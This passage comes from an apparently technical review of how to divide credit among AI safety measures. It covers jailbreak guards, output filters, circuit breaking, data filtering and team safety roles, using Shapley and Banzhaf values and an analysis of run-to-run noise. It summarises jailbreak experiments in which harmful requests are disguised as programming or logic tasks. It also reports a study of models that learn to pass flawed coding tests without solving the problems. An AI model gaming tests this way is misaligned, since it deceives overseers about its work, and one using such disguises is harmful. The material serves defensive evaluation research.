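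However, a share of refusals does not measure the guard's causal effect, so the researchers also ran the same attacks without it. The table shows the results when WildGuard read the disguised text that the attacker sent. Each row covers 100 requests.

| Model and disguise | Refusals by guard | Refusals by model | Guard's share | Attack success without guard | Attack success with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
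| InternVL3-8B, programming task | 28 | 34 | 45% | 57% | 48% |
| InternVL3-8B, formal logic | 30 | 44 | 41% | 39% | 25% |
| Pixtral-12B, programming task | 28 | 35 | 44% | 60% | 44% |
| Pixtral-12B, formal logic | 30 | 43 | 41% | 51% | 31% |

The guard blocked 28 to 30 requests in each test but reduced successful attacks by only 9 to 20 percentage points. Many of the blocked requests would have failed anyway. (Separate judges decided whether an answer was a refusal and whether it was harmful, and some answers counted as both, which is why the first row's refusals and successful attacks exceed 100.)

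Counting which component refused each request credits the guard as if it were always added before the model's own safety training. The guard gets credit for every request it blocks, and the model gets credit only for refusing what is left. Comparing the system with and without the guard credits the guard as if it were added last. A Shapley value for refusals would average the guard's credit in these two positions. To calculate it, the designer would need to know how often the guard blocks requests in front of a model that never refuses, and how often the model refuses without a guard.

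A guard's share of refusals can be much larger than its effect. When the researchers sent 100 requests to InternVL3-8B as images, the system with an image-reading guard refused all of them, and the guard produced 99 of those refusals. With a text-only guard that blocked nothing, the model still refused 91, so the image-reading guard added only about nine. In front of Pixtral-12B, which answers such requests much more readily, the same guard cut attack success from 60 to 2 per cent. The guard's effect depended on the model behind it and cannot be inferred from its share of refusals.

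Giving a guard the plain request also inflates its estimated causal effect. WildGuard then appeared to reduce the attack success rate by 38 to 59 percentage points instead of 9 to 20. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in ECSO, a defence that can check a model's answer and write a new one from a caption of the image. With the plain request in its internal prompts, ECSO reduced the attack success rate by 8 to 38 points in four tests. With the disguised request, its effect ranged from a 7-point reduction to a 4-point increase, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

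The plain request helped ECSO mainly at the step that writes the new answer, although the researchers had expected it to help mainly with recognising harm. When they changed the text at each step separately, changing it in the harm check made no significant difference, while changing it in the answer-writing step lowered attack success by 18 and 26 points on the two programming-task tests. In that step the model was answering the plain request, which it was more likely to refuse than the disguised attack.

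SemanticSmooth, which rewrites the prompt in several ways and votes on the answers, did not have this problem. On InternVL3-8B it cut the success rate of attacks disguised as programming tasks from 57 per cent to 2 or 3 per cent, whichever version of the request its voting step received. Its protection came from rewriting what the attacker sent, so the extra information did not help.

An evaluator can make this mistake without noticing. Zhang and colleagues found that a widely used benchmark stores the plain request beside the text the attacker sends, without labeling which is which. They found no published result inflated by the mix-up, and they present it as a hazard in the software rather than a widespread error. In a factorial test, it would distort the result for every coalition that includes the guard.

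## What have experiments on combinations found?

No published study appears to calculate Shapley values for a portfolio of safety measures from tests of all or most of its combinations. Researchers more often test only a few. With *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety framework for small language models, attacks succeed 0.25 per cent of the time with all stages on, 6.75 per cent without the input check, and 16.5 per cent without the input and output checks. These tests measure the stages' contributions in only one order of removal. Zhou and colleagues estimated Shapley values from many combinations, but for attacks rather than safety measures.

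The closest full factorial experiment tested components of an AI agent. It shows how credits and interactions behave in practice, but it doesn't estimate any safeguard's worth. However, a few studies have tested every combination of two or three safety measures, which is enough to calculate credits for those small sets.

### Five components of an agent

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested five blocks of text that developers add to a language model's instructions to make it work as an agent. The blocks tell the model to plan, use search tools, keep notes (memory), reason in a set format, and reflect after each step. Liu ran all 32 combinations on 100 questions from each of two benchmarks, HotpotQA and GSM8K. HotpotQA questions require several pieces of information. Their F1 score measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. GSM8K has school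 mathematics problems, scored by the share answered correctly.

The table gives Shapley values for the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1. Liu reports the values in the first two columns, and the third column is calculated from Liu's scores for all 32 combinations on the larger model.

| Component | HotpotQA, 8B | GSM8K, 8B | HotpotQA, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.194 | +0.302 |
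| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 | +0.003 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 | −0.001 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 | −0.010 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 | −0.023 |
| Sum | 0.164 | 0.240 | 0.271 |

On HotpotQA, the 8B model scored 0.047 with no components and 0.210 with all five. Efficiency requires the credits to sum to the difference, 0.163, and they do apart from rounding. The credit for tool use is 0.177, which can exceed the whole improvement because memory and planning have negative credits. Those two credits sum to −0.045, and the three positive credits sum to 0.209.

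Liu says that tool use captures 70 per cent of the value. This is tool use's credit, 0.177, divided by 0.254, the sum of all the credits with their minus signs ignored. The same credit is 109 per cent of the actual improvement.

Liu warns that the credit for tool use also reflects the ability to submit answers, because the same block of text defines the command for submitting a final answer. Agents without that block had no set way to answer. On GSM8K, the credits sum to 0.240, exactly the accuracy of the full agent, so the model without any components must have scored about zero. This was probably because it could not submit answers properly, rather than because it could not do school arithmetic.

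### An additive pattern and a large three-way term

Liu fitted two regressions to the 8B model's 32 HotpotQA scores. The main-effects regression gives each component one fixed effect, regardless of which other components are on. The pairwise regression adds a term for each of the ten pairs of components.

| Model | Fitted numbers | Variation explained | Variation explained in held-out combinations |
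|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects | 6 | 91.6% | 87.2% |
| Pairwise | 16 | 93.7% | 74.8% |

For the last column, Liu left out each combination in turn and predicted its score from the other 31. The pairwise model did worse because it fitted 16 numbers to only 32 scores and so picked up noise. Liu concludes that the components' effects are mainly additive.

Yet Liu also reports a Harsanyi dividend of +0.175 for tool use (T), structured reasoning (S) and reflection (R). This is as large as the credit for tool use. The published scores reproduce it, apart from rounding:

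$$\begin{aligned} m(TSR) &= v(TSR) - v(TS) - v(TR) - v(SR) + v(T) + v(S) + v(R) - v(\varnothing) \\ &= 0.271 - 0.217 - 0.212 - 0.054 + 0.284 + 0.099 + 0.050 - 0.047 = 0.174. \end{aligned}$$

With tool use on, structured reasoning and reflection each lower the score when added alone, but their combined effect is 0.126 higher than the sum of their separate effects. With tool use off, it is 0.048 lower than the sum. The three-way term is the difference between these two interactions.

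Both findings can hold because neither regression contains a three-way term, so comparing them doesn't test for one. Whether tool use is on also explains 86 per cent of the variation among the 32 scores, which accounts for most of the main-effects model's fit. The model can therefore fit well even if it misses how the other components work together.

The dividend also adds up small errors. The main-effects model misses the eight scores in the formula by only 0.026 on average, but seven of the eight misses shift the dividend in the same direction, so all eight together add up to 0.174.

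The dividend also describes only agents without memory or planning. The same eight-score calculation gives +0.163 with only planning on, −0.003 with only memory on, and +0.057 with both on. The average over all four settings is 0.098, and a regression term of that size would explain only about 2 per cent of the variation.

Liu calls the three-way term the largest interaction in the data, but the table contains one slightly larger in magnitude, a four-way dividend of −0.177 for the same three components and memory. This dividend is the change in the three-way term, from +0.174 to −0.003, when memory is switched on.

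The 95 per cent interval for the three-way term is wide, from +0.004 to +0.352. Liu obtained it by resampling the 100 questions from a single run, so it does not include variation between runs. Liu calls the finding exploratory.

### Ten runs instead of one

Liu repeated 16 of the HotpotQA combinations with ten seeds each. The table shows seven of them.

| Components switched on | F1 in the first run | Mean F1 over ten runs |
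|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.284 | 0.233 |
| Tool use, memory | 0.180 | 0.227 |
| Tool use, reasoning, reflection | 0.271 | 0.220 |
| Tool use, reasoning | 0.217 | 0.215 |
| Tool use, reflection | 0.212 | 0.193 |
| All five | 0.210 | 0.177 |
| All except memory | 0.254 | 0.170 |

Tool use alone still ranked first. It beat the full agent in eight of ten runs, by 0.056 on average, and a difference this large would be unlikely if the two were equally good (p = 0.023). Liu's table compares tool use with ten alternatives, and only six of the differences are statistically significant, even before correction for multiple tests.

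The rest of the ranking was much less stable. The agent with everything except memory was third in the first run, but had the lowest mean of the 11 combinations in Liu's ten-run table. The agent with tool use and memory rose to second.

The interaction between structured reasoning and reflection, with tool use on, fell from 0.126 to 0.045. If the scores without tool use stayed the same as in the first run, the three-way term would fall to about 0.09. Much of the drop comes from the score for tool use alone, which the formula adds and which was unusually high in the first run.

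### Greedy selection and larger models

Greedy selection starts with the best single component, adds whichever other component helps most, and stops when no addition helps. On HotpotQA it stops at tool use alone, which is also the best combination Liu found. Liu reports that on GSM8K it also stops at tool use, with an accuracy of 0.22, and misses the combination of tool use, structured reasoning and reflection, which has an accuracy of 0.43.

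This is inconsistent with the published GSM8K scores. A greedy search would not stop at 0.22, because tool use with reflection scores 0.33. No pair in the table scores higher, and adding structured reasoning to this pair gives the best combination, so greedy selection would have found it.

Liu also argues that the components often violate diminishing returns. In 183 of 325 comparisons, a component added more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. For example, structured reasoning lowered the score by 0.068 when added to tool use alone, but raised it by 0.094 when planning and reflection were also on. Reversals like this could mislead a greedy search. However, the 95 per cent interval for the share of violations is 43 to 66 per cent, which includes the roughly 50 per cent that random errors around a purely additive pattern would produce. None of the 20 largest violations was significant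 after correction for multiple comparisons.

The effects also differed between models. Adding reflection to tool use lowered the HotpotQA score by 0.072 on the 8B model and raised it by 0.072 on the 70B model. Reflection's Shapley value on the 70B model is still about zero because reflection lowered the score in other combinations. The three-way interaction term was +0.174 on the 8B model and −0.054 on the 70B model.

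On the 70B model, the full agent scored 0.372 and the best combination scored 0.441, but the difference comes from one run and is not significant. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the eight combinations that Liu tested all scored between 0.395 and 0.398. Liu suggests that unnecessary components do less harm to more capable models, but notes that the two Llama models differ in more than size. The credits from the 8B model are therefore a poor guide to agents built on stronger models.

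### Every combination of three guards

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested defences that check a prompt before the model sees it (input guards), change the prompt (input modification), or check the model's answer (output guards). They measured protection as the percentage reduction in attack success, averaged over five attacks on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, so a model without any defence scores zero.

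Their tests include every combination of three input guards and every combination of three output guards. The input guards are a perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability; PromptGuard, a small classifier; and a 20-billion-parameter guard that the study labels OSS. The main results do not include Shapley values, but the scores are enough to calculate them.

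| Guard | Effect alone | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley value | Credit for change in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter (input) | 19.2 | 4.9 | 11.7 | −5.7 |
| PromptGuard (input) | 54.0 | 10.8 | 32.0 | −0.4 |
| OSS (input) | 70.1 | 17.6 | 43.5 | −3.5 |
| Sum, input guards | 143.3 | 33.3 | 87.2 | −9.6 |
| LlamaGuard (output) | 67.0 | 10.0 | 36.9 | −1.7 |
| WildGuard (output) | 70.8 | 14.1 | 40.9 | −2.8 |
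| XGuard (output) | 15.8 | 0.9 | 6.8 | −3.4 |
| Sum, output guards | 153.6 | 25.0 | 84.6 | −8.0 |

These real guards behave much like the invented overlapping filters. The effects of each guard used alone add up to far more than the joint effect, and the leave-one-out effects add up to far less. But all three measures rank the real guards in the same order, which they did not do for the invented duplicates.

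The last column divides the loss in usefulness in the same way. Luo and Han measured usefulness by how often a judge preferred the defended model's answers to a reference model's, using three newer models. The perplexity filter provides 13 per cent of the three input guards' protection but causes 59 per cent of their loss in usefulness. XGuard provides 8 per cent of the output guards' protection but causes 43 per cent of their loss in usefulness.

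With the third input guard off, the interaction between PromptGuard and OSS is −41.8 points. It would be −37.9 if guards of the same strength were independent, so these two overlap slightly more than independent guards would. The interaction between PromptGuard and the perplexity filter is −3.6, compared with −10.4 for independent guards, so they overlap less than independent guards would.

These comparisons are rough because the score averages over different attacks. It also counts an attack as successful for a harmful request if any of several attempts gets through, which can make guards look complementary. For example, if one guard stops only the first of two attempts and another stops only the second, the attack succeeds against either guard alone but fails against both together.

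A fourth output guard, GuardReasoner, shows what a designer can do with a nearly complete set of tests. Luo and Han give scores for 14 of the 16 combinations of the four output guards, counting the empty one. The two missing combinations are GuardReasoner with LlamaGuard and GuardReasoner with XGuard. If adding a guard never reduces protection, both missing scores must lie between 67.2 and 79.0. The Shapley values then have narrow ranges:

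- WildGuard: 29.5 to 31.5
- LlamaGuard: 24.8 to 26.7
- GuardReasoner: 24.4 to 26.4
- XGuard: 5.0 to 7.0

The missing tests could change the order of the middle two guards, but not which guard ranks first or last. Random variation in the measured scores would widen all four ranges.

### Combining stages, and the order of operations

Luo and Han also tested selected combinations across stages. The input pair, PromptGuard and OSS, reduced attack success by 82.3 per cent, the output pair, LlamaGuard and WildGuard, by 83.7 per cent, and all four guards together by 94.6 per cent. If each pair counts as one player, the input pair gets 46.6 points and the output pair 48.0. Their interaction is −71.4, compared with −68.9 if the stages were independent. Although this difference is only 2.5 points, the four guards leave 5.4 per cent of the original attack success, nearly twice the 2.9 per cent expected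 under independence.

Dividing the 94.6 points among the four guards would require results for all 16 combinations, but the tests within each stage and this final test cover only eight. For two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Luo and Han tested only the combinations they recommend. Those results show that the combinations still work, but a designer can't calculate any interaction between stages from them.

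When two methods both modify the input, their interaction can depend on the order in which they are applied. One method adds a safety reminder to the prompt and another adds worked examples of refusals. Alone, the reminder cuts attack success by 18.1 per cent and the examples cut it by 12.1 per cent. Applying the reminder first and then the examples cuts it by 21.9 per cent, while the opposite order cuts it by 30.5 per cent. The interaction is −8.3 in the first case and +0.3 in the second.

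The value function $v(S)$ assigns each coalition one score, so the designer must fix the order in which the system applies the two methods before calculating credits. Averaging over orders in the Shapley formula does not solve this, because those are the orders in which safeguards join the coalition, not the order in which the system applies them. Liu found a similar effect in a preliminary test, where changing the order of the planning and tool-use blocks in the prompt changed the agent's score by up to 62 per cent.

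### A safety document and a safety lead

Some safety measures work by changing how agents share responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied teams of one manager agent and eight coding agents, all running on the same model. In each of two tasks, the teams had to build software with a safety goal and a business goal that could not both be fully met. On both tasks, teams generally did worse on safety than a single agent.

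The researchers tested two measures, separately and together. In one, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system. In the other, the manager appointed one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the code. With the unmodified team, these tests cover all four combinations, so the published gains, which pool results from five Anthropic models, are enough to calculate the interaction and both Shapley values.

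| Task | Document alone | Lead alone | Both | Interaction | Credit to document | Credit to lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis triage | 15.2 | 26.4 | 31.8 | −9.8 | 10.3 | 21.5 |
| News recommender | 5.3 | 1.5 | 8.5 | +1.7 | 6.15 | 2.35 |

The sepsis score is the percentage of patients with sepsis whom the software selects for treatment. The recommender's score is the percentage of its 50 recommended articles that are not misinformation. The lead gets about two thirds of the credit on the sepsis task but just over a quarter on the recommender task, so the value of each measure depends on the task.

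Srinivasan and colleagues think the measures work in different ways. A regression on the sepsis runs linked 76 per cent of the lead's gain to more testing, discovery and repair of harmful results, compared with 6 per cent of the document's gain. The researchers do not treat these percentages as causal, because agents chose whether to do these things. The document seems to make agents more cautious instead. Even if the mechanisms differ, the combined gain may not equal the sum of the separate gains, because both measures can lead the software to treat the same patient.

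Pooling also hides large differences between models. On the sepsis task, the interaction was −48 points for Mythos Preview, −10 for Opus 4.7, −9 for Opus 4.6, −2 for Sonnet 4.6 and +1 for Opus 4.1. Each combination had about 30 runs per model, and scores varied from run to run with a standard deviation of roughly 27 points, so the standard error of one model's interaction is about 10 points. Only the interaction for Mythos Preview is clearly different from zero.

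Part of that result occurs because the scale ends at 100. The document alone raised Mythos Preview's score by 53.5 points and the lead alone raised it by 78.9, so the two together could not have raised it by the sum, 132.4.

The researchers also tried peer review, group chat and other ways of assigning responsibility, but they did not test every combination, so Shapley values for the whole set of measures cannot be calculated from the data.

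### Data filtering with circuit breaking

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) studied two safety measures for models whose weights anyone can download and modify. Data filtering removes documents related to biological threats before training, so that the model never learns their contents. Circuit breaking trains the model further, after the initial training, to disrupt its internal processing of harmful text.

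Filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing knowledge, over ten times as many as existing methods applied after training withstood. They could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped against such prompts, so O'Brien and colleagues call filtering and circuit breaking complementary. None of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined further training with information in the prompt.

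The released models include combinations of filtering and later safety training. Calculating an interaction or Shapley values would again require all four scores, measured on the same attack. Each filtered version takes a lot of compute to produce, because filtering requires training the model again from the start, on 550 billion tokens in this study.

Although the measures were found to be complementary, the sign of their interaction depends on how the model is scored. Suppose, for simplicity, that filtering stops only attacks by further training and circuit breaking stops only attacks through the prompt. If the score is the share of these two attack types that the model withstands, it is 0 with neither measure, 0.5 with either one alone and 1 with both, so the interaction is zero. If the model scores 1 only when it withstands both types, and 0 otherwise, it scores 0 with neither measure,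 0 with either one alone and 1 with both, so the interaction is +1.

### When the full system contains something extra

An experiment with four configurations may not test all four combinations of two safeguards. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) tested small artificial servers that imitate language-model applications. One had no defences, one had a filter that refuses suspicious phrases, and one had usage controls such as a limit on requests per second. The fourth had both the filter and the usage controls, but it also required authentication for access to tools and removed passwords and personal data, so no configuration combined only the filter and the usage controls.

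An automated scanner found 40 vulnerabilities in the first server, 25 in the server with the refusal filter, 6 in the server with the usage controls and none in the server with the full set. The filter alone removed 15 findings, and the controls alone removed 34. The joint effect of these two safeguards cannot be calculated from the server with the full set, because its two additional defences may have removed some of the remaining findings.

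Even so, if adding a defence never creates new findings, the filter and the controls together remove between 34 and 40 findings. Their interaction is then between −15 and −9, so the two overlap. The usage controls had removed every jailbreak finding, although Maiorano did not design them to stop jailbreaks. Maiorano attributes such unexpected results to the request limit, which interrupted the scanner's tests. Part of the apparent overlap therefore reflects how the scanner sends its requests, and an attacker who sent them more slowly might not reach the limit.

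## How much of an attribution is random variation between runs?

Each combination of safeguards in a factorial experiment is called a *cell*, and running the same cell again usually gives a different score. In Liu's study of agent components, for example, the estimate of one interaction shrank by almost two thirds when the number of random seeds rose from one to ten.

When a safeguard is a form of training, the random seed sets the starting values of some weights and the order of the training examples. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three safety-training recipes on the same model, Qwen3-8B. At matched points in training, the two versions differed by up to 2.3 percentage points in how often they answered harmful requests unsafely, and by up to 8 points in how often they refused harmless requests from one test set. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the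 variation between training runs that differed only in the seed was roughly twice the sampling error usually reported for evaluations.

A single trained model's responses to the same prompt also vary, because it picks its words partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often the decision to refuse a prompt flipped between attempts. The average rate was 19.4 per cent at temperature 1, a common setting for this randomness, and 7.8 per cent at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove it.

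The test attacks are a sample too. If a coalition would stop 80 per cent of all the attacks it might face, the number it stops in a random sample of 100 has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4.

Judges add random variation of their own, and the wording of their instructions can also shift the results in ways that repeating the test with the same wording would not reveal. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), one judge model used 12 differently worded sets of instructions, and the harmful rate it reported for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 per cent. Automated attack searches also vary between runs, a problem that *The Great Pretender* (2026) examines.

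A designer who cannot test every coalition has to sample some, and the estimates vary with the sample. Thies and colleagues prove an upper bound on this variance for the estimator that corrects their tree-based predictions. For a given number of sampled coalitions, the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of safeguards, $n$, for single credits, with $n$ for pairs and with $n^2$ for groups of three. Going from 10 safeguards to 20 therefore raises the bound by 30 per cent for a single credit but doubles it for a pair.

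### What a bootstrap over attacks leaves out

Evaluators often calculate an interval for a score with a *bootstrap*. Given 100 measured results, they draw 100 at random, allowing repeats, recalculate the score, and do this thousands of times. The spread of the recalculated scores estimates how much the score would change with another sample of attacks. But all the results come from the same trained model, so the spread doesn't measure how much the score would change with another training run. *OSCC* (2026), which studies learning in games with hidden information, therefore recommends stating both the unit of training and the unit of evaluation.

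Suppose the true percentage of attacks a model stops varies between training runs, with a mean of 80 per cent and a standard deviation of 4 points. If one trained model is tested on 1,000 attacks, the bootstrap standard error is about 1.3 points, but the actual standard error, which includes variation between runs, is 4.2. With 10,000 attacks, the bootstrap figure falls to 0.4 but the actual one is still 4.0. Testing on more attacks therefore narrows the bootstrap interval without making the result much more reliable.

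Repeating runs on a fixed set of attacks has the opposite fault of leaving out variation from the choice of attacks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a test result into variation in the model's answers and variation from the choice of questions. Suppose two models always give the same answers, and one gets 50 of 100 questions right while the other gets 52. Repeated runs would show no variation. But with new questions of the same kind, each score would have a standard deviation of about 5, so the difference of 2 is no evidence that one model is better. Results that should apply to new attacks and new training runs need to include both kinds of variation.

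### Two studies that used the training run as the unit

A two-by-two experiment shows how much the choice of unit can matter. In *LocusRL*, Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained a conventional neural network and a language model, Qwen, to play Connect Four, each with and without extra rewards based on another language model's scores for moves. They used three training seeds and played 180 games with each version.

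| System | Wins without extra rewards | Wins with extra rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional network | 93 | 96 |
| Qwen | 75 | 65 |

The interaction is (65 − 75) − (96 − 93) = −13 wins in 180 games, or −7.2 percentage points. Resampling games within each seed gave a 95 per cent interval of −11.7 to −2.8, which excludes zero. The interactions for the three seeds were −18.3, −1.7 and −1.7, and a standard t interval calculated from those three numbers runs from about −31 to +17, which includes zero.

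A test that counted games gave p = 0.002 for the drop in Qwen's wins, while a test that counted seeds gave p = 1. The results differ because the games were not independent. Ten matched games accounted for all of Qwen's losses from the extra rewards, and all ten came from one seed and repeated the same pair of move sequences.

Luan and colleagues then trained seven more seeds. The interaction was positive in four, negative in two and zero in one. The effect of the extra rewards on Qwen alone ranged from −17.2 to +16.7 points, averaging −0.2. The researchers do not attribute the interaction to a single change, because the two systems also differed in their training data and learning rules.

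Three seeds could not have settled the question even if they had agreed more closely. The researchers used a sign test, which gives the probability of a split at least this uneven between positive and negative results if each were equally likely. With $k$ nonzero results, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is $2^{1-k}$, which is 0.25 for three seeds and first falls below 0.05 at six.

In another study, the result still held when runs were the unit of comparison. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied models that learn to pass flawed coding tests without solving the problems, a habit that can lead to misaligned behaviour elsewhere. They first trained a model on invented documents that present such cheating as acceptable, to see whether this would prevent the spread. Misalignment scores were instead higher with the documents, ranging from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared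 with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without them.

The error bars in the main results come from a bootstrap over evaluation samples. In an appendix, Jose and Stastny warn that this can understate the variation between runs, and they repeat the tests with one score per run. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, and only the actual division gives a difference this large, so p = 1/126, or 0.008, which is the smallest p-value possible with so few runs.

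This limit becomes a problem when a designer tests many pairs. A portfolio of seven measures has 21 pairs, and a common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.0024. A test whose p-value cannot go below 0.008 cannot meet that threshold, however strong the interaction. A sign test would need at least ten seeds, all giving an interaction of the same sign.

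### From errors in cells to errors in credits

Suppose the score in each cell has an independent error with standard deviation $s$. Credits and pair terms are weighted sums of scores, so the variance of each is $s^2$ times the sum of its squared weights. With three safeguards, the Shapley value gives A's four marginal contributions weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Each weight applies to two scores, so the variance is

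$$2\left(\tfrac19+\tfrac1{36}+\tfrac1{36}+\tfrac19\right)s^2 = \tfrac59 s^2,$$

and the standard error is about $0.75s$. The Shapley interaction index of A and B uses all eight scores, each with a weight of plus or minus one half. Its variance is $8 \times \tfrac14 s^2 = 2s^2$, and its standard error is about $1.41s$.

Averaging $r$ runs in every cell divides these errors by $\sqrt{r}$. The last column below gives the number of runs per cell needed for a 3-point effect to be at least two standard errors from zero.

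| Quantity, with three safeguards | Standard error, one run per cell | With s = 4 points | Runs per cell for a 3-point effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.75s | 3.0 | 4 |
| Leave-one-out effect, or effect alone | 1.41s | 5.7 | 15 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.41s | 5.7 | 15 |
| Interaction in one context | 2s | 8.0 | 29 |
| Triple dividend | 2.83s | 11.3 | 57 |

With fifteen runs in each of eight cells, 120 in total, a designer would detect a true 3-point interaction only about half the time, because the measured value falls below the threshold as often as above it. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 29 runs per cell.

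These errors affect some conclusions much more than others. Luo and Han's three input guards had Shapley values of 43.5, 32.0 and 11.7. If the scores had independent standard errors of 4 points, the difference between any two Shapley values would also have a standard error of 4 points, so the ranking would probably be right after a single run. Their results also suggested that two of the guards overlap 3.9 points more than independent guards would. That estimate would have a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the extra overlap could easily be noise.

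### Using the same seeds in every cell

If a seed makes every configuration score unusually high, using it in all the cells removes much of its effect from the differences between them. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the variance of a difference between two configurations that share $n$ seeds:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{paired}} = \operatorname{Var}_{\text{independent}} - \frac{2}{n}\operatorname{Cov}(Y_1, Y_0),$$

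where $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ are their scores on the same seed. Sharma tested this in a simulated economy where a government learns to set taxes, with or without a universal basic income. Over 22 seeds, the correlations between the two versions' outcomes ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, basic income lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95 per cent interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 with shared seeds, but −0.097 to +0.018 when the analysis treated the runs as independent.

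If every two cells in a portfolio have the same correlation $\rho$, sharing seeds multiplies the standard error of every credit and pair term by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At $\rho = 0.9$, the error of the pair index falls from 5.7 points to 1.8, and two runs per cell are enough to reach the precision that would take fifteen with independent seeds.

Using the same seed in two cells doesn't help if their results are uncorrelated, and it makes the estimated difference between them less precise if the correlation is negative. The correlation is likely to be weak when the seed controls a language model's choice of words. If one cell includes a safeguard that rewrites the prompt, the model starts from different text, and the same seed can lead to an unrelated answer. Wang calls fixing the seed brittle because it works only on exactly the same model.

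Sharing trained models can also increase the error in a credit. Suppose A is a form of safety training, B and C are filters, and each retraining produces a random shift in the score, with standard deviation $s$, that is the same in all four cells that include A. If a single trained model serves all four cells, the shift cancels out of A's interactions but adds an error of $s$ to A's credit. Training a separate model for each cell reduces that error to $0.53s$ but leaves an error of $s$ in A's pair indices. Training four models and testing each one in all four cells is better, because it reduces the error in A's credit to $0.5s$ and still removes the shift from the interactions. In practice the filters would stop some of the same attacks as the training, so the cancellation would be incomplete.

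Using the same attacks to test every combination of measures is easier. Wang reports that on HumanEval, a test with 164 programming questions, the smallest detectable difference between two models' overall scores is about 11 percentage points when the questions aren't matched. Comparing the models question by question lowers this to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

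### Why the credits still add up

Credits calculated from noisy scores satisfy efficiency exactly. If each measured score is $\hat v(S) = v(S) + \varepsilon(S)$, where $\varepsilon(S)$ is the error, then

$$\sum_i \hat\phi_i = \hat v(N) - \hat v(\varnothing) = v(N) - v(\varnothing) + \varepsilon(N) - \varepsilon(\varnothing).$$

The total has a standard error of $1.41s$. Errors in all the other cells cancel out of the total but can change how the rule divides it. In the running example, suppose that A alone measures 66 instead of 60, B and C together measure 74 instead of 80, and every other score is right. The credits become 34 for A, 28 for B and 18 for C. They still sum to 80, but A and B, which are duplicates, appear to differ by 6 points.

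*Shapley Values with Uncertain Value Functions* (2023) proves that efficiency holds in general when the value function has a random part. In that setting, a player that never changes the fixed part can still receive credit from the random part. A useless safeguard can therefore have nonzero credit even when the credits sum to the correct total.

### Banzhaf values as a response to noise

Wang and Jia (2023), in *Data Banzhaf*, propose changing the weights on coalitions instead of running more tests. They trained an image classifier with five different seeds and ranked 20 training images by credit in each run. The average correlation between runs was 0.038 for rankings by Shapley value, 0.001 for rankings by leave-one-out effect, and 0.856 for rankings by Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions of the other players equally. Shapley rankings of safeguards should be more stable, because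 each safeguard has a larger effect than a single training image.

To explain the result, Wang and Jia define a *safety margin*. They consider two players whose average contributions differ by at least $\tau$ at every coalition size. The margin is the smallest total error in the scores, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors, that could reverse the players' order. They prove that no other semivalue has a larger margin than the Banzhaf value. Their formulas give these margins, in multiples of $\tau$:

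| Safeguards | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 3.72 | 5.66 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.84 | 16 |

With three safeguards there is no advantage, because the difference between the credits of A and B is the same under both rules:

$$\phi_A - \phi_B = \tfrac12[v(A)-v(B)] + \tfrac12[v(AC)-v(BC)].$$

The rankings are therefore always identical. With seven safeguards and independent errors, the difference between two credits has a standard error of $0.38s$ under the Shapley value and $0.25s$ under the Banzhaf value.

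Much of the extra error in Shapley values comes from a few cells. With seven safeguards, four of the 128 cells account for 79 per cent of the variance in a safeguard's credit: the empty portfolio, the safeguard alone, the full portfolio, and the full portfolio without that safeguard. Across all seven safeguards, these are the 16 cells with none, one, six or seven safeguards on. A designer can keep the Shapley value and run these 16 cells five times each and the others once. This takes 192 runs and reduces the standard error of a credit from $0.32s$ to $0.18s$, about the same as the Banzhaf value's standard error with 128 runs.

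Banzhaf values also give up efficiency, which Wang and Jia consider acceptable in machine learning because many uses need only a ranking. Changing the weights changes what the credit measures. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, describe the weights as an assumption about which coalitions are likely or relevant. For a designer who plans to run all seven safeguards in a portfolio, the most relevant case is the one where the other six are on. That case has a weight of 1/7 in a Shapley value but only 1/64 in a Banzhaf value.

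Li and Yu (2023) later found, in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, that the best weights depend on the noise. The safety margin assumes the worst possible errors, whereas they model noise that depends on which players are present. Their rule includes each of the other players with probability $w$, so $w = 0.5$ gives the Banzhaf value and $w = 1$ gives leave-one-out. They prove that the most robust choice is 0.5 if a player's presence and absence contribute equally to the noise. If absence contributes more, the best $w$ is higher, which gives more weight to larger coalitions. In their experiments, no single value of $w$ was best across all datasets.

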